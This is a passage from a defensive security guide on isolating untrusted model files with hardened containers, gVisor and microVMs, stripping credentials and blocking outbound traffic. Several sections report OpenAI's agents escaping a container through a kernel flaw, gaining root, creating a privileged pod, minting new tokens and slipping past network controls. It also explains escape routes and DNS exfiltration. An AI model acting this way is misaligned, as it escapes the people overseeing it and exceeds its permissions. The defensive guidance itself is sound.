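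- Capabilities split the powers of the root account into separate permissions, such as mounting disks or changing network settings. A container can start with few or none of them.
- System-call filters limit the requests that a program can make to the kernel. Programs make these requests, or system calls, whenever they open a file or start another program.

*Goldilocks Isolation* (Moore and Zenla, 2025) notes that containers began with namespaces alone and gained the other layers over time. All the layers depend on the host's kernel, which also handles the container's system calls. If a permitted call reaches a flaw in the kernel, an attacker may be able to take over the kernel and remove every other restriction, which is called a container escape. *Tracekit Box* (2026) notes that a kernel bug in one container is present in all of them.

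InfoQ's *Copy Fail and Dirty Frag* (2026) describes two such flaws, neither of which namespaces blocked. Copy Fail, which the security company Theori disclosed on 29 April 2026, had been in Linux since 2017. Linux keeps recently used files in a page cache in memory, which all containers on a machine share. The flaw let an ordinary user alter cached files without permission, including programs that run as root. Eight days later, the researcher Hyunwoo Kim disclosed Dirty Frag, which had the same effect through other parts of the kernel.

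Theori's AI tool found Copy Fail in about an hour of scanning, so more such discoveries are likely. UW–Madison's *Linux Kernel Privilege Escalation to Root Vulnerabilities Tracker* has nine entries dated May to July 2026. All nine had patches and public exploit code, and attackers were already exploiting two of the vulnerabilities. A hardened container would probably block some of these attacks, because they depend on kernel features that few containers need, but nobody can know in advance which feature will contain the next flaw.

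On 19 July, OpenAI's agents used a different kernel flaw to escape from a container in the company's research environment and become root on the underlying machine. The container ran Artifactory, an internal package server. The flaw (CVE-2026-53362) was in Linux's IPv6 networking code. UW–Madison's *Cybersecurity Announcement* lists kernels from version 6.0 as affected and gives a fixed version for each of five release series, the newest being 7.1.3. A researcher had submitted an exploit only 15 days before the agents used the flaw, so a team that updates its kernels monthly may be too slow.

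### gVisor and microVMs

Google's gVisor puts a second kernel, called Sentry, between the container and the host. Sentry is an ordinary program that handles most of the container's system calls itself. To escape the container, an attacker has to find a flaw in Sentry, then a flaw in the host's kernel that Sentry's limited set of system calls can reach. *Shrinking the Kernel Attack Surface Through Static and Dynamic Syscall Limitation* (2025) rates gVisor's isolation as weaker than a full virtual machine's because gVisor still relies on the host's operating system. Some programs also fail in gVisor because it doesn't support every system call.

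A microVM is a small virtual machine that starts quickly and runs its own minimal Linux kernel. Amazon Web Services developed Firecracker, which creates microVMs and provides their virtual devices. Kata Containers runs each container in a lightweight virtual machine, using Firecracker or one of several similar programs, and lets teams keep their usual container tools.

An attacker who takes over the kernel in a microVM controls only that virtual machine. Copy Fail, for example, would alter the microVM's page cache but not the host's. To reach the host, the attacker needs another flaw, either in the program that manages the microVM or in KVM, the part of the host's Linux kernel that runs virtual machines.

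Firecracker exposes few devices for an attacker to exploit. AWS described the original version as having only a virtual network card, a virtual disk and a one-button keyboard for resetting the machine. A companion program called the jailer confines Firecracker itself, in case an attacker breaks out of the microVM. In *AI Code Sandboxes*, Andronchik and Lokhmakov (2026) found that Firecracker's filter allowed 55 of Linux's more than 300 system calls to the host, while gVisor's allowed 84.

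The speeds in this table come from Moore and Zenla, who ran all the systems on one machine.

| | Hardened container | gVisor | MicroVM |
|---|---|---|---|
| What an attacker must break | The host's kernel, or the software that starts containers | Sentry, then the host's kernel through a narrow set of calls | The microVM's manager or KVM, usually after taking over the guest's kernel |
| Start-up time | 0.57 seconds (Docker) | 0.68 seconds | 1.9 seconds (Kata), 2.4 seconds (Firecracker) |
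| Speed of pure calculation | Baseline | Within 0.5% of Docker | Kata within 0.5% of Docker; Firecracker half as fast |
| Time for a job with many small files | Baseline | About 1.7 to 2.6 times as long | Kata about 1.6 to 2.2 times as long; Firecracker could not run the test |
| GPU support | Through the vendor's driver and toolkit | Selected versions of NVIDIA's driver | A whole GPU for each virtual machine with Kata; not standard in Firecracker |

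The small-file test built the Linux kernel from source. Moore and Zenla work for Edera, which sells a competitor to gVisor and Kata, and they compare each system with that product. The table gives ranges because a comparison such as "59% faster" can mean either 59% less time or 59% more speed. Each result is an average of only five runs.

### What the extra isolation costs

Start-up time hardly matters for intake work, because even the 2.4 seconds that Moore and Zenla measured is short compared with downloading and converting a model. Their figure includes everything up to a running container, whereas AWS's advertised boot time for Firecracker, under 125 milliseconds, covers only the virtual machine. *Sandlock* (2026) argues that containers and microVMs are too cumbersome for a Python call that lasts 50 milliseconds, but few intake jobs are that short.

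Isolation also slows calculation very little, because the program's instructions run directly on the processor. Firecracker's poor result in the table probably came from the container software around it, which used the four available processors inefficiently. gVisor's *Performance Guide* reports little overhead for training a small neural network in TensorFlow, even with an older and slower method of intercepting system calls.

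gVisor's main slowdown is in file access. *Caging the Agents* (2026), which describes a healthcare company's use of gVisor, reports a slowdown of 20% to 40% when reading files from start to finish. The *Performance Guide* reports no significant basic overhead for raw disk access. Both can be right because gVisor's developers measured on a disk slow enough to hide the extra work. If the email team's 438 MB checkpoint normally takes one second to read, a 40% slowdown adds less than half a second.

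The slowdown is more noticeable with a dataset of a million small images, because each file needs several system calls. Reading the images directly from their archive avoids much of this. gVisor also has a faster file mode, directfs, in which Sentry opens permitted files itself. The gVisor project describes the slower mode as more secure because Sentry cannot work with files itself and has to go through a separate process. The slower mode is the better choice for untrusted files unless the delay becomes a real problem.

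### Differences between products

A sandbox's type doesn't determine how secure it is. Andronchik and Lokhmakov tested five products with their default settings and counted how many of 14 kernel features, each linked to past exploits, code in the sandbox could reach. The count was 5 for gVisor, 7 for e2b (which uses Firecracker), 11 for microsandbox, 11 for Daytona and 12 for arrakis. Two of the three microVM products, microsandbox and arrakis, did no better than Daytona, which uses ordinary containers.

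These counts probably make the microVMs look worse than they are. In a microVM, a system call normally goes to the guest's own kernel, so a flaw in that kernel doesn't directly expose the host. Daytona's containers used the host's kernel, and Andronchik and Lokhmakov found no system-call filter on any thread of the program that started them. A team should therefore confirm that its container software applies a filter.

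Arrakis did worst partly because code in the sandbox could use KVM to start virtual machines of its own. This feature, nested virtualization, became dangerous in July 2026, when a KVM flaw called Januscape (CVE-2026-53359) was disclosed. Someone with root in a virtual machine could use the flaw to crash the host or possibly take it over (Arnold, 2026, *Januscape vulnerability CVE-2026-53359 mitigations available*). The flaw affects only hosts that allow nesting, and a job that opens a file doesn't need to start another virtual machine. The team should therefore turn nesting off on the machine that runs its microVMs.

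Firecracker has had flaws too. AWS's *CVE-2026-5747* (2026) describes one that let root in a microVM crash Firecracker or, under further conditions, run code on the host. It affected versions 1.13.0 to 1.14.3 and 1.15.0. According to Andronchik and Lokhmakov, self-hosted e2b still used version 1.14.1 by default in May 2026, a month after AWS announced the flaw. That version was vulnerable unless e2b had added the fix to its own build. Across the five products, the delay in adopting fixes ranged from none to more than 471 days, so a microVM that nobody updates may be less safe than a container on a well-maintained host.

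### Settings for a hardened container

Most container software has permissive default settings because it has to run many kinds of programs. A job that reads one artifact and writes one output needs almost none of those permissions.

| Setting | What it prevents |
|---|---|
| Run as an unprivileged user | Using root's rights, which many escapes require |
| Remove all capabilities | Mounting disks, changing network settings and similar administrative actions |
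| Allow no new privileges | Gaining rights by starting a program that runs as root |
| Filter system calls | Reaching rarely used parts of the kernel |
| Make the root filesystem read-only | Altering the loader or its libraries so that a later step runs the attacker's code |
| Provide a small temporary folder | Filling the host's disk |
| Mount no host folders except the read-only artifact and the empty output folder | Reading or changing the host's files |
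| Leave out the container engine's socket | Ordering the engine to start another container with full access to the host |
| Limit memory | Exhausting the host's memory and crashing other jobs |
| Limit processes | Starting so many processes that the host stops responding |
| Limit running time | Occupying the processors indefinitely |

Exposing the container engine's socket to a container is the most dangerous configuration mistake. Programs use the socket to send commands to the engine, and developers sometimes mount it so that a container can build or start others. In most installations, access to the socket is effectively root access to the host.

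"Privileged" mode is nearly as bad because it restores the capabilities and removes most other restrictions. OpenAI reports that its agents created a privileged pod at Hugging Face with full access to the host, so they did not need to find a kernel flaw.

The limits should fit the job. A script that converts the 438 MB checkpoint may hold both the original arrays and a copy in memory, which takes about 900 MB, plus space for Python and PyTorch. A memory limit of 4 GB leaves plenty of room. The process limit also counts threads, and PyTorch may start one for each processor core, so 256 is safer than a very low number. A time limit of ten minutes is generous for a file of this size. Docker has no setting for maximum running time, so the program that starts the container has to stop it.

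A temporary folder kept in memory counts towards the memory limit. PyTorch can fail with a confusing error if its data-loading processes run out of shared memory, for which Docker provides only 64 MB by default. Raising the shared memory limit is much safer than switching to privileged mode to get rid of the error.

These settings reduce the number of kernel flaws that an attacker can reach. Theori recommended a filter rule against Copy Fail that blocks a type of socket programs use to access the kernel's encryption functions. Loading a model doesn't require this socket. The "no new privileges" setting would have stopped code in the container from using an altered program to become root, but not from altering the shared copy of that program.

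Some container software, such as Podman, can run entirely without root on the host, so root inside the container is an ordinary user outside it. *CVE-2026-31431* (2026) reports a laboratory test in which the Podman setup used on the GNOME desktop project's build machines contained the Copy Fail exploit. This is useful evidence that hardening works, but it covers one exploit and one configuration. Rootless containers also depend on unprivileged user namespaces, which UW–Madison recommends turning off as a temporary defence against the IPv6 flaw. Installing the kernel patch removes the need to choose between rootless containers and that defence.

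### GPUs

A GPU adds complicated software to the barrier between a container and its host. Programs in an ordinary container send requests to the GPU driver, which runs in the host's kernel. The driver accepts many kinds of requests from unprivileged programs, so a flaw in it can give a program in the container direct access to the host. OSV describes such a flaw in AMD's driver for GPU computing (CVE-2026-43206), which let an unprivileged program write outside the memory the kernel had reserved and possibly gain higher privileges.

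The toolkit that makes a GPU available to a container is another target, because it runs on the host with elevated permissions. Two recent flaws in NVIDIA's Container Toolkit affected many machines used for machine learning:

- CVE-2025-23266 was in the hooks, small programs that prepare a container as it starts. According to Tenable's *NVIDIA Container Toolkit < 1.17.8 Multiple Vulnerabilities (July 2025)*, an attacker could use it to run code with elevated permissions. GCVE's *CVE-2025-23266* (2025) lists toolkit versions up to 1.17.7 as affected, along with versions up to 25.3.0 of the GPU Operator, which manages GPU software on Kubernetes. Version 1.17.8 of the toolkit fixed it.
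- CVE-2026-24260 was a timing flaw, in which something could change between the toolkit's check and its use. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-24260* (2026) lists toolkit versions up to 1.19.0 and GPU Operator versions up to 26.3.1 as affected. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-24260* gives 1.19.1 as the fixed version of the toolkit.

Hardening the container offers limited protection against such flaws because the toolkit runs outside the container. The published attack on the 2025 flaw used a malicious container image, so a team that built its own image and mounted only the artifact was less exposed.

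gVisor can run most programs that use CUDA, NVIDIA's system for GPU computing. gVisor's *GPU Support* explains that a component called nvproxy passes the program's requests to NVIDIA's driver on the host, and that it supports only selected driver versions. The requests still reach the host's driver, though. gVisor's *Nvidia Driver Proxy* (2023), the original design note, says the project does not aim to isolate GPU work beyond what the driver and hardware already do. gVisor therefore protects the rest of the kernel much better than it protects the GPU driver.

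A virtual machine can avoid this problem through passthrough, which gives it direct control of a physical GPU. The driver then runs in the guest's kernel, so a driver flaw compromises only the guest. The host needs an IOMMU, hardware that restricts the memory a device can access. Without it, the guest could use the GPU to read or change the host's memory.

GPU passthrough to a virtual machine is harder to set up than a GPU container. Docker's *Enable NVIDIA GPU passthrough* describes support in Docker's virtual-machine sandboxes as experimental. This support requires a Linux host with an Intel or AMD processor and an NVIDIA card that nothing else is using. Kata Containers can also pass GPUs through. Firecracker launched without any device passthrough and has since begun to add it, but the documented example is a disk, so a team should test its own GPU before relying on it.

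Passthrough also reduces performance. *MaLV-OS* (2025) found that it increased training time on recent NVIDIA hardware by an average of 13%, and by more when a job used more GPUs. Older studies had found almost no slowdown.

Much intake work can avoid all of this by running on a CPU. Converting a checkpoint mostly means copying numbers from one file to another, and checking a schema means comparing names, sizes and shapes. Neither needs a GPU's fast arithmetic. PyTorch can load arrays into ordinary memory even if the publisher saved them from a GPU. A very large model may not fit in memory, but publishers usually split such models into several files, which a script can convert one at a time.

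The email team can therefore convert its checkpoint on a cheap machine without a GPU driver or toolkit. It needs the GPU only for fine-tuning, which uses the converted safetensors file and the library's own code for BERT. If a model depends on remote code, the publisher's code still runs during training, so training needs a virtual machine with its own GPU or a whole machine that the team can erase afterwards.

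### OpenAI's microVM requirement

On 20 July 2026, the day after its agents escaped from the Artifactory container, OpenAI changed its policy to require a microVM for every job on its research system. The system had previously given each training or evaluation job an isolated container. OpenAI's later plan requires any high-risk or untrusted model code to run in a sandbox based on virtual machines, with separate network controls at the sandbox and in the surrounding cluster.

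This is good evidence that OpenAI no longer considered ordinary containers strong enough for this work, but its agents were unusually capable attackers and ran with some safeguards turned off. Someone who uploads a malicious checkpoint usually can't adapt the attack to each machine that loads it, unless they gain a live connection to the sandbox.

MicroVMs would also have solved only part of the problem. On 9 July, two agents separately gained root in the virtual machine that held their test sandbox. One of them then tried to reach the internet, and OpenAI's network controls blocked it until it found a way through Artifactory. Running each job in its own microVM would have made it harder to gain root but would not have closed the route through Artifactory. The escape on 19 July began in the package server's container rather than a test container, which explains why OpenAI's plan covers supporting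 services as well as sandboxes.

### The case for ordinary containers

Ordinary containers are easier to run on rented machines than microVMs are. Most cloud machines are already virtual machines, so running a microVM on one requires the provider to allow nested virtualization. Otherwise, the user has to rent a physical machine. In early 2025, Moore and Zenla reported that the cheapest physical machine on Amazon's cloud cost more than $4 an hour, compared with less than one cent for the smallest virtual machine.

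Ease of use affects security. *SideKernel* (2026) reports that most people who use AI coding agents don't run a sandbox at all, even though many are available. A hardened container that an engineer uses for every file protects a team better than a microVM that the engineer skips when in a hurry. Containers also avoid some flaws in virtualization software. For example, code in an unprivileged container could not exploit the Januscape flaw, because it doesn't have permission to start virtual machines.

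A small team can get much of the benefit of both by renting a virtual machine for one intake job, running a hardened container on it and deleting the machine afterwards. An attacker who escapes the container reaches a nearly empty machine and must exploit a flaw in the cloud provider's virtualization to go further. This protection holds only if the machine has no cloud role or other credentials.

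### A rule for choosing

The choice depends on how likely the file is to run code, what an escape would expose and whether other people's jobs share the machine.

| Type of file | Disposable machine with nothing else on it | Machine with valuable data or other work | Machine shared with other tenants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data only, with a simple parser, such as safetensors or plain text | Hardened container | Hardened container | gVisor or microVM |
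| Can run code or needs a complex decoder, such as pickle, HDF5 or video | Hardened container | gVisor or microVM | MicroVM |
| Comes with remote code | Hardened container | MicroVM | MicroVM, or preferably a separate machine |

On any machine that matters, a job that has remote code and needs a GPU should run in a virtual machine with its own GPU rather than in gVisor or a container. Where the table lists both gVisor and a microVM, gVisor is usually simpler on a cloud machine without nested virtualization. A microVM is better if the loader uses system calls that gVisor doesn't support.

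The email team's pickled checkpoint belongs in the middle row. The team would need gVisor or a microVM to convert it on the engineer's usual GPU machine, which has access to customer data. A hardened container is enough on a rented machine that the team deletes after the conversion.

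## Removing credentials

Even a microVM can't protect a token that the loading process can read. Most credentials available to that process are there by default or for convenience, and it doesn't need them.

### Where credentials reach a loading process

| Place | What code in the job could get | How to remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Environment variables | Hub tokens, cloud keys and API keys | Start the job with a short list of permitted variables |
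| Configuration files in the home directory | Saved logins for Hugging Face, cloud providers and Git | Give the job an empty home directory |
| Agent sockets | Use of the engineer's SSH keys while the socket is connected | Don't mount or forward the socket |
| Image layers | Keys that someone copied in while building the image | Replace the keys, then rebuild the image without them |
| Kubernetes service-account token | An identity that the cluster accepts | Turn off automatic mounting |
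| Instance metadata service | The machine's cloud role | Use a machine with no role, and block the service |
| Shared caches with write access | A way to change files that other jobs load | Mount caches read-only, or give each job its own |
| Database connection strings | A password, usually a long-lived one | Have a trusted process outside the sandbox write results to the database |

Hugging Face's client library saves the user's login token in the same folder as its download cache by default. An engineer who mounts the whole folder to avoid downloading a model twice also gives the job the token. Mounting only the `hub` subfolder, read-only, avoids exposing the token.

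An SSH agent holds an engineer's unlocked keys and uses them to approve logins to other machines. Code with access to the agent's socket can't copy the keys, but it can log in to any machine that accepts them. A search for key files in the container would not reveal this access.

A container image is a stack of layers, each recording the changes from one build step. If one step adds a key and a later step deletes it, programs in the container can no longer read the key, but anyone who can download the image can recover it from the earlier layer. Build tools can make a secret available to a single step without saving it in any layer.

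A writable cache is a risk even if it contains no secrets, because a job without credentials can alter a file that a job with credentials will later load. In 2024, for example, the cloud security company Wiz found that code running while Hugging Face built a user's Space could overwrite other customers' container images in a shared internal registry.

### Service-account tokens

Kubernetes gives every pod an identity called a service account and, by default, places a token for that account in a file inside the pod. A pod with no specified account gets the default one for its namespace, a named part of the cluster. According to AWS's *Identity and Access Management*, the default account can only read public information about the cluster's interface. But if someone gives it more permissions to make one program work, every other pod that uses the account gets them too.

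A job that parses a file doesn't need to call the Kubernetes API. Kubernetes' *Configure Service Accounts for Pods* describes how to turn off the automatic token for a service account or a single pod by setting `automountServiceAccountToken` to `false`. The pod's setting takes precedence, so a copied job definition that sets it to `true` can restore the token unless the cluster rejects such pods. The setting doesn't affect tokens that a pod mounts separately, such as those AWS uses to give a pod its own cloud role.

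Encrypting the cluster's stored secrets doesn't make a token with broad permissions any safer. As trackr.live's *Valid Credentials and Overbroad Grants* (2026) points out, Kubernetes decrypts a secret for anyone who has permission to read it.

### How a process gets the machine's cloud role

Programs on a cloud machine often need other services, such as storage. To avoid saving a permanent key on the disk, an operator can attach a role to the machine. The metadata service then supplies temporary keys for that role. On AWS, a process gets them in three steps:

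1. It asks the metadata service, at a fixed local address, for a session token.
2. It uses the session token to request the role's credentials.
3. The service returns a set of temporary keys, which also work from other machines until they expire.

A process doesn't need a password to get keys from the instance metadata service, because the service identifies only the machine, not the program. AWS's *Retrieve security credentials from instance metadata* explains that AWS's programming libraries fetch and use these keys automatically. A script can therefore read private storage with no credential in its code, files or environment, and its author may not realise it uses one. AWS also issues new keys before the old ones expire, so code that keeps running on the machine keeps its access.

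The service also returns the machine's start-up script, according to AWS's *Access instance metadata for an EC2 instance*, so the script shouldn't contain secrets either.

SUSE's *Kubernetes Security Best Practices* warns that containers in a pod can, by default, reach the cloud metadata service on AWS, Azure, Google Cloud and DigitalOcean. On AWS, a pod can get the node's role even if it has a narrower role of its own.

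In 2024, Wiz's researchers uploaded a malicious pickled model to Hugging Face, which ran their code on the company's prediction service. The code got the node's role from the metadata service and used it to obtain a Kubernetes identity, which let the researchers read secrets in the cluster. Wiz recommended blocking pods from reaching the metadata service. Hugging Face's dataset workers could still reach it in July 2026, so the earlier repairs probably didn't cover them.

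### Three ways to block the metadata service

The hop limit restricts how many network steps the reply containing the session token can travel. A container usually connects through a virtual network on its host, which adds a step. With a limit of 1, the reply reaches programs on the host but not those in the container.

The machine must also require session tokens. Convox, a platform for deploying software, notes that the older version of the service needs no token and ignores the limit. The result also depends on how the container connects to the network. Latacora's *ECS on EC2* (2025) tested Amazon's container service, ECS, with tokens required and a limit of 1.

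| Networking mode | Could the container reach the service? | Setting that blocks it |
|---|---|---|
| Bridge: a virtual network on the host | No | The hop limit, or a firewall rule on the host |
| awsvpc: a separate network interface for each task | Yes | `ECS_AWSVPC_BLOCK_IMDS=true` |
| Host: the host's own network | Yes | `ECS_ENABLE_TASK_IAM_ROLE_NETWORK_HOST=false` |

The setting for host mode also stops tasks from using their own roles, which is a problem for many programs but not for a job that should have no role.

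Default hop limits are often too high. AWS's *IMDSv2* gives a default of 2 for Amazon Linux 2023, so that containers can use the metadata service, and Convox's default is 3. AWS also suggests raising the limit to 2 if a container has trouble reaching the service, so an engineer fixing an unrelated error may remove the protection. AWS's *Configure the Instance Metadata Service options* explains that a value set at launch overrides the account and machine image defaults, so the launch settings are the best place to set the limit.

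A firewall on the host can block requests to the instance metadata service. AWS's *Limit access to the Instance Metadata Service* suggests allowing only listed users to reach it, since that also blocks software added later. On Linux, these rules disappear after a restart unless the operator saves them, and they must also cover the service's IPv6 address if that address is enabled. Kubernetes network policies can also block the service if the cluster's network software enforces them. AWS security groups and network access control lists can't block it because, as Latacora explains, they don't apply to its address.

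Giving the machine no useful cloud role is the most dependable method because it still works if someone changes the network. On a machine rented for a single job, the team can leave out the role and turn off the metadata service.

A Kubernetes node on AWS needs some permissions to join the cluster and give pods their network addresses, and AWS advises against turning off the service on the node. The team can still reduce the role's permissions by moving the ones for network addresses to a separate identity. Even minor permissions can help an attacker. Wiz's researchers needed the cluster's name to get their Kubernetes identity, and found it because the node's default role could list machines.

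If the email team has to convert its checkpoint in a shared cluster, it should use a minimal node role, a network policy and a hop limit of 1 together.

### Getting inputs without credentials

A job without credentials can't download private files, so a trusted program has to supply them. In the simplest setup, the platform copies the files before the job starts, mounts them read-only and collects the output afterwards. This suits most intake work, because the team knows in advance which files the job needs.

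SageMaker, AWS's service for training and running models, offers this arrangement as an option called network isolation. According to AWS's *Run Training and Inference Containers in Internet-Free Mode* (2026), an isolated container gets no AWS credentials and can't make outbound connections, even to Amazon's own storage. AWS re:Post, the company's support site, explains that SageMaker's processes on the machine download the data and pass it to the container. Those processes use a role the team has assigned to the job, but the container never receives that role's keys. SageMaker also uploads the results.

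Network isolation is off by default in SageMaker. AWS requires it for models from its Marketplace, which come from outside sellers. Two of SageMaker's standard containers, for Chainer and reinforcement learning, don't support it because they need direct access to storage. If a training job uses several machines, its containers can still communicate with each other. The results still need the usual release checks.

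Sometimes the inputs a job needs aren't known in advance. For example, the job may have to read a dataset's index to find which of 5,000 archives contain English text. A broker, which is a small trusted program outside the sandbox, can then hold the storage credential, fetch archives on request and pass back only the files. It has to check every request against a fixed list of allowed files. Otherwise, untrusted code could use it to fetch other data the credential can access, such as customer emails, which is known as a confused deputy problem. If the job can request files only by their number on the list, rather than by address, the broker is also harder to misuse for sending data out.

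A third option is a short-lived link, often called a pre-signed URL. Its signature allows one action on one object, such as downloading a particular file, until a set time. Creating the link requires a credential but using it doesn't, so anyone who copies the link can use it, and it needs to stay out of logs. Using the link requires a connection to the storage service, so it belongs in the fetch stage rather than the open stage.

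### Limiting a credential that the job needs

A fetch job may need a token for a private repository, and a training job may need a credential to read a dataset that is too large to copy. Each credential should cover only the necessary files and actions, expire soon after the job is expected to finish, and be used only by that job.

A Kubernetes pod can request a token that works with only one service and expires after a set time. The token in the documentation's example works only with a secrets store and lasts two hours. The cluster also stops accepting a pod's tokens about a minute after the pod's scheduled deletion.

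These limits fail if the job can create new credentials. The July 2026 agents could request new service-account tokens, some valid for 24 hours, and the requester can choose which services a token works with. Trackr.live notes that restricting each token to one service stops a thief from using it elsewhere, but not from requesting another. A stolen signing key is worse because its holder can make tokens with any lifetime. Even after the owner replaces the key, some services may accept the old one for hours, until they refresh their saved list of trusted keys. A job that opens untrusted files should therefore have no permission to issue tokens or read signing keys.

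If each job has its own identity, the team can tell which job a leaked token came from and revoke it without interrupting the others.

### A shared key compared with a ten-minute link

Suppose the email team runs 50 intake jobs a day, all using one key that can read and write 2,000 files in cloud storage, including customer emails and finished models. The team replaces the key every 180 days. Halfway through that period, code in a malicious checkpoint steals whatever credential its job has.

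| | Shared long-lived key | Ten-minute link to the checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Files the thief can read | All 2,000 | One, which the attacker wrote |
| Files the thief can change | All 2,000 | None |
| Time available if nobody notices | 90 days | At most ten minutes |
| Jobs that could have leaked it | About 4,500 | One |
| Repairs to storage | Replace the key everywhere and check every file for changes | None |

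The key would remain valid about 13,000 times as long as the link, but the link's narrow scope matters more than its short lifetime. At 100 MB per second, a program can copy 60 GB in ten minutes, so a ten-minute key to all the storage could still expose every customer email. Short lifetimes help most when a thief saves credentials for later or passes them on. In July 2026, for example, a ten-minute link would probably have expired before the agents shared it on their message board.

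A link that gives access to only one file offers much less protection if that file contains the customer emails, so the platform should copy the file into the sandbox instead.

### Common failures

Notebooks often expose credentials because their code runs in a long-lived process. The process inherits the environment of the server that started it and keeps any credentials the engineer enters later. If the engineer logs in to Hugging Face and later opens a stranger's dataset, the dataset's loader runs with access to the Hugging Face token. A coding assistant in the same notebook can also use the token. The engineer should instead send the dataset to a separate sandboxed job and open only the result in the notebook.

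Zero Hunt's *AI Agent Post-Exploitation Is Real* relays an account by the security company Sysdig of an attack on 10 May 2026. The attacker exploited a flaw in Marimo, a notebook program, and took two cloud credentials from the machine, then retrieved an SSH key from a secrets store and copied a database, all in under an hour. The attacker got in through the notebook software, not a dataset, but code from a malicious dataset could have read the same credentials.

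Credentials also often enter containers through mounts added for debugging. When a file fails to load, an engineer may mount their home directory to try a fix, then forget to remove the mount from the job's definition. Every later run can then read the engineer's saved logins. A small launcher can prevent this by comparing the job's mounts and environment variables with a fixed list and refusing to start the job if it finds anything extra.

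A role shared by every job on a machine can undo limits set elsewhere. Latacora describes an attack called ECScape, in which a container with few permissions uses the machine's role to impersonate Amazon's container management software. AWS then sends the container the credentials of every task on that machine.

Managed platforms have had similar problems. In November 2024, Unit 42's *ModeLeak* described how a malicious model on Google's Vertex AI could copy a customer's other models, because one service account could read them all. Google fixed that flaw. In March 2026, Unit 42's *Double Agents* showed that code in an AI agent on the same platform could get a default identity from the metadata service and read every storage bucket in the customer's project. Google now recommends replacing that identity with a dedicated service account that has only the permissions the agent needs.

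## Closing outbound network access

The email team's fine-tuning sandbox has no credentials, but it contains customers' messages, and malicious code could send them anywhere the network allows. Containers usually start with full outbound access. Kubernetes, for example, permits every outbound connection from a pod until someone adds a policy restricting them.

A team can restrict this access at three levels:

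| Level | What it blocks | What it misses | Jobs it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| No network interface | All network traffic, including name lookups | Mounted sockets and folders, logs and result files | Converting and checking files; training on one machine |
| Default-deny policy, which refuses every connection that no rule permits | Most connections to other machines | The job's own node, some protocols, and any name server that the rules permit | Training across several machines; jobs that need one internal service |
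| Filtering proxy with an allowlist | Connections to sites that are not on the list | Data sent to a permitted site or relayed through one; flaws in the proxy | The fetch stage |

### No network interface

A container without an external network interface has only a loopback connection, which carries data between its own processes. Docker provides this through its `none` network mode, and Firecracker gives a microVM a network card only if the operator configures one. A mistaken firewall rule can't reopen outside access because there is no outside connection to filter. AWS gives this as a reason to use SageMaker's network isolation over the rules of a private cloud network, which take more work and which customers might misconfigure.

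Code can still reach outside the container through something the operator has mounted. One example is a Unix socket, a file that lets programs on the same machine exchange data without a network interface. If the operator mounts the socket of a database or logging service, the job can use whatever connections that service has. A shared folder is just as risky if another program copies its contents to the cloud.

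Most intake work can run in a container with no network interface except loopback. PyTorch's data-loading processes need only loopback and shared memory, as does training on several GPUs in one machine. Training across several machines needs a network. Kubernetes has no setting that starts an ordinary pod with only loopback, so a team that uses it has to block outbound traffic with a network policy or run the job elsewhere.

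### Default-deny policies

Kubernetes stores network policies but relies on a network plug-in, the software that connects the pods, to enforce them. Kubernetes' *Network Policies* warns that a policy has no effect if the plug-in doesn't support it. The cluster still accepts and lists the policy, so an engineer who checks only the configuration will think the pod is isolated.

A policy leaves several gaps even when the plug-in enforces it:

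- A pod can always exchange traffic with its own node, including any service that listens there.
- The guarantee covers only three protocols: TCP, UDP and SCTP. Some plug-ins let other traffic through, such as the ICMP messages that the ping tool uses, and these can carry data.
- Policies only add permissions. If a second policy permits a destination for the same pod, the first can't forbid it.
- A pod that starts before the plug-in has processed a new policy may run unprotected for a while. The team should therefore create the policy well before the first job.
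- Most plug-ins don't apply policies separately to pods that use the host's own network.

The policies also can't log blocked connections, although some plug-ins offer this themselves.

Firewall rules on a Linux host can leave traffic over IPv6, the newer internet addressing system, unfiltered. The traditional tool, iptables, covers only IPv4, while ip6tables covers IPv6. The team has to write every rule for both or turn IPv6 off in the sandbox. A Kubernetes policy that denies everything avoids this problem because it doesn't list any addresses, but the gap can return when someone adds a rule that permits or excludes particular address ranges.

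Link-local addresses, which work only on a machine's immediate network, also have to be blocked on the host. Traffic to them never crosses a router, so a firewall at the edge of the network can't stop it. Cloud providers use these addresses for the metadata service, and some use them for name and time servers too. Linux normally gives every IPv6 interface a link-local address automatically, so a sandbox may have one even if nobody assigned it an IPv6 address.

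### Name lookups

Before a program connects to a named site, it looks up the site's address through the Domain Name System (DNS). A server called a resolver handles the lookup and, if it doesn't have the answer, forwards the query to the server responsible for that domain. An attacker who owns a domain can run that server and record the queries it receives. Malicious code can therefore send out stolen data by putting it in a name under the attacker's domain and looking up that name, without connecting to the attacker's site.

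A DNS name can have up to 253 characters, which leaves room for about 140 bytes of data. One lookup is enough to steal a Hugging Face token. At 100 lookups a second, stealing 50 MB of customer emails would take about an hour.

Teams often reopen outbound access through DNS by accident. According to the Kubernetes documentation, a policy that denies all egress also blocks DNS, so jobs that use names need a separate rule permitting the cluster's DNS service. That service usually forwards lookups of external names to an external resolver, so a rule meant for internal names also lets external lookups out. Docker's "internal" networks have no outside route, but in some configurations Docker's own resolver still forwarded lookups from them until a fix in 2024 (CVE-2024-29018).

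A job with no network doesn't need DNS. If a job needs one internal service, the operator can write that service's address into the container's hosts file. If the job uses a proxy, the proxy can look up each name after checking it against the allowlist.

### Filtering proxies

A filtering proxy makes connections on a job's behalf and blocks any destination not on its allowlist. It works only with a default-deny policy that lets the job reach nothing except the proxy, because the usual proxy settings are environment variables, which hostile code can ignore.

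On an ordinary HTTPS connection, the proxy can usually read the site's name but not the encrypted request, so it can't distinguish an upload from a download. To do so, it has to decrypt the traffic, which requires installing the proxy's certificate in the container.

Hugging Face serves many files from separate storage addresses, so the allowlist needs those as well as the hub's main address. The entries should be narrow, because permitting a cloud provider's whole storage domain would also allow connections to storage that an attacker rents from the same provider.

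The proxy can also limit the amount of data a job sends. OpenAI now monitors approved connections for unusual volumes and signs of data theft. The requests needed to download the email team's 438 MB checkpoint add up to a few kilobytes, so the proxy could safely stop any fetch job that sends more than 1 MB. The limit would protect the customer emails better than it would protect a token, because a token fits in a single request.

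### Offline mode

Operators can put Hugging Face's libraries in offline mode by setting the environment variables `HF_HUB_OFFLINE` and `TRANSFORMERS_OFFLINE`. The blog post *hermetic docker images with hugging face machine learning models* recommends setting them in a container image that already includes the model, so that deployments don't fail when the hub is down. Offline mode also makes a missing file easier to diagnose, because the library reports an error instead of waiting for a connection.

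Offline mode prevents accidental downloads but doesn't stop hostile code from connecting to the network, because only the libraries check the variables that turn it on. A malicious file can change those variables, use a different library or open a connection itself, so offline mode is useful only in addition to a network block.

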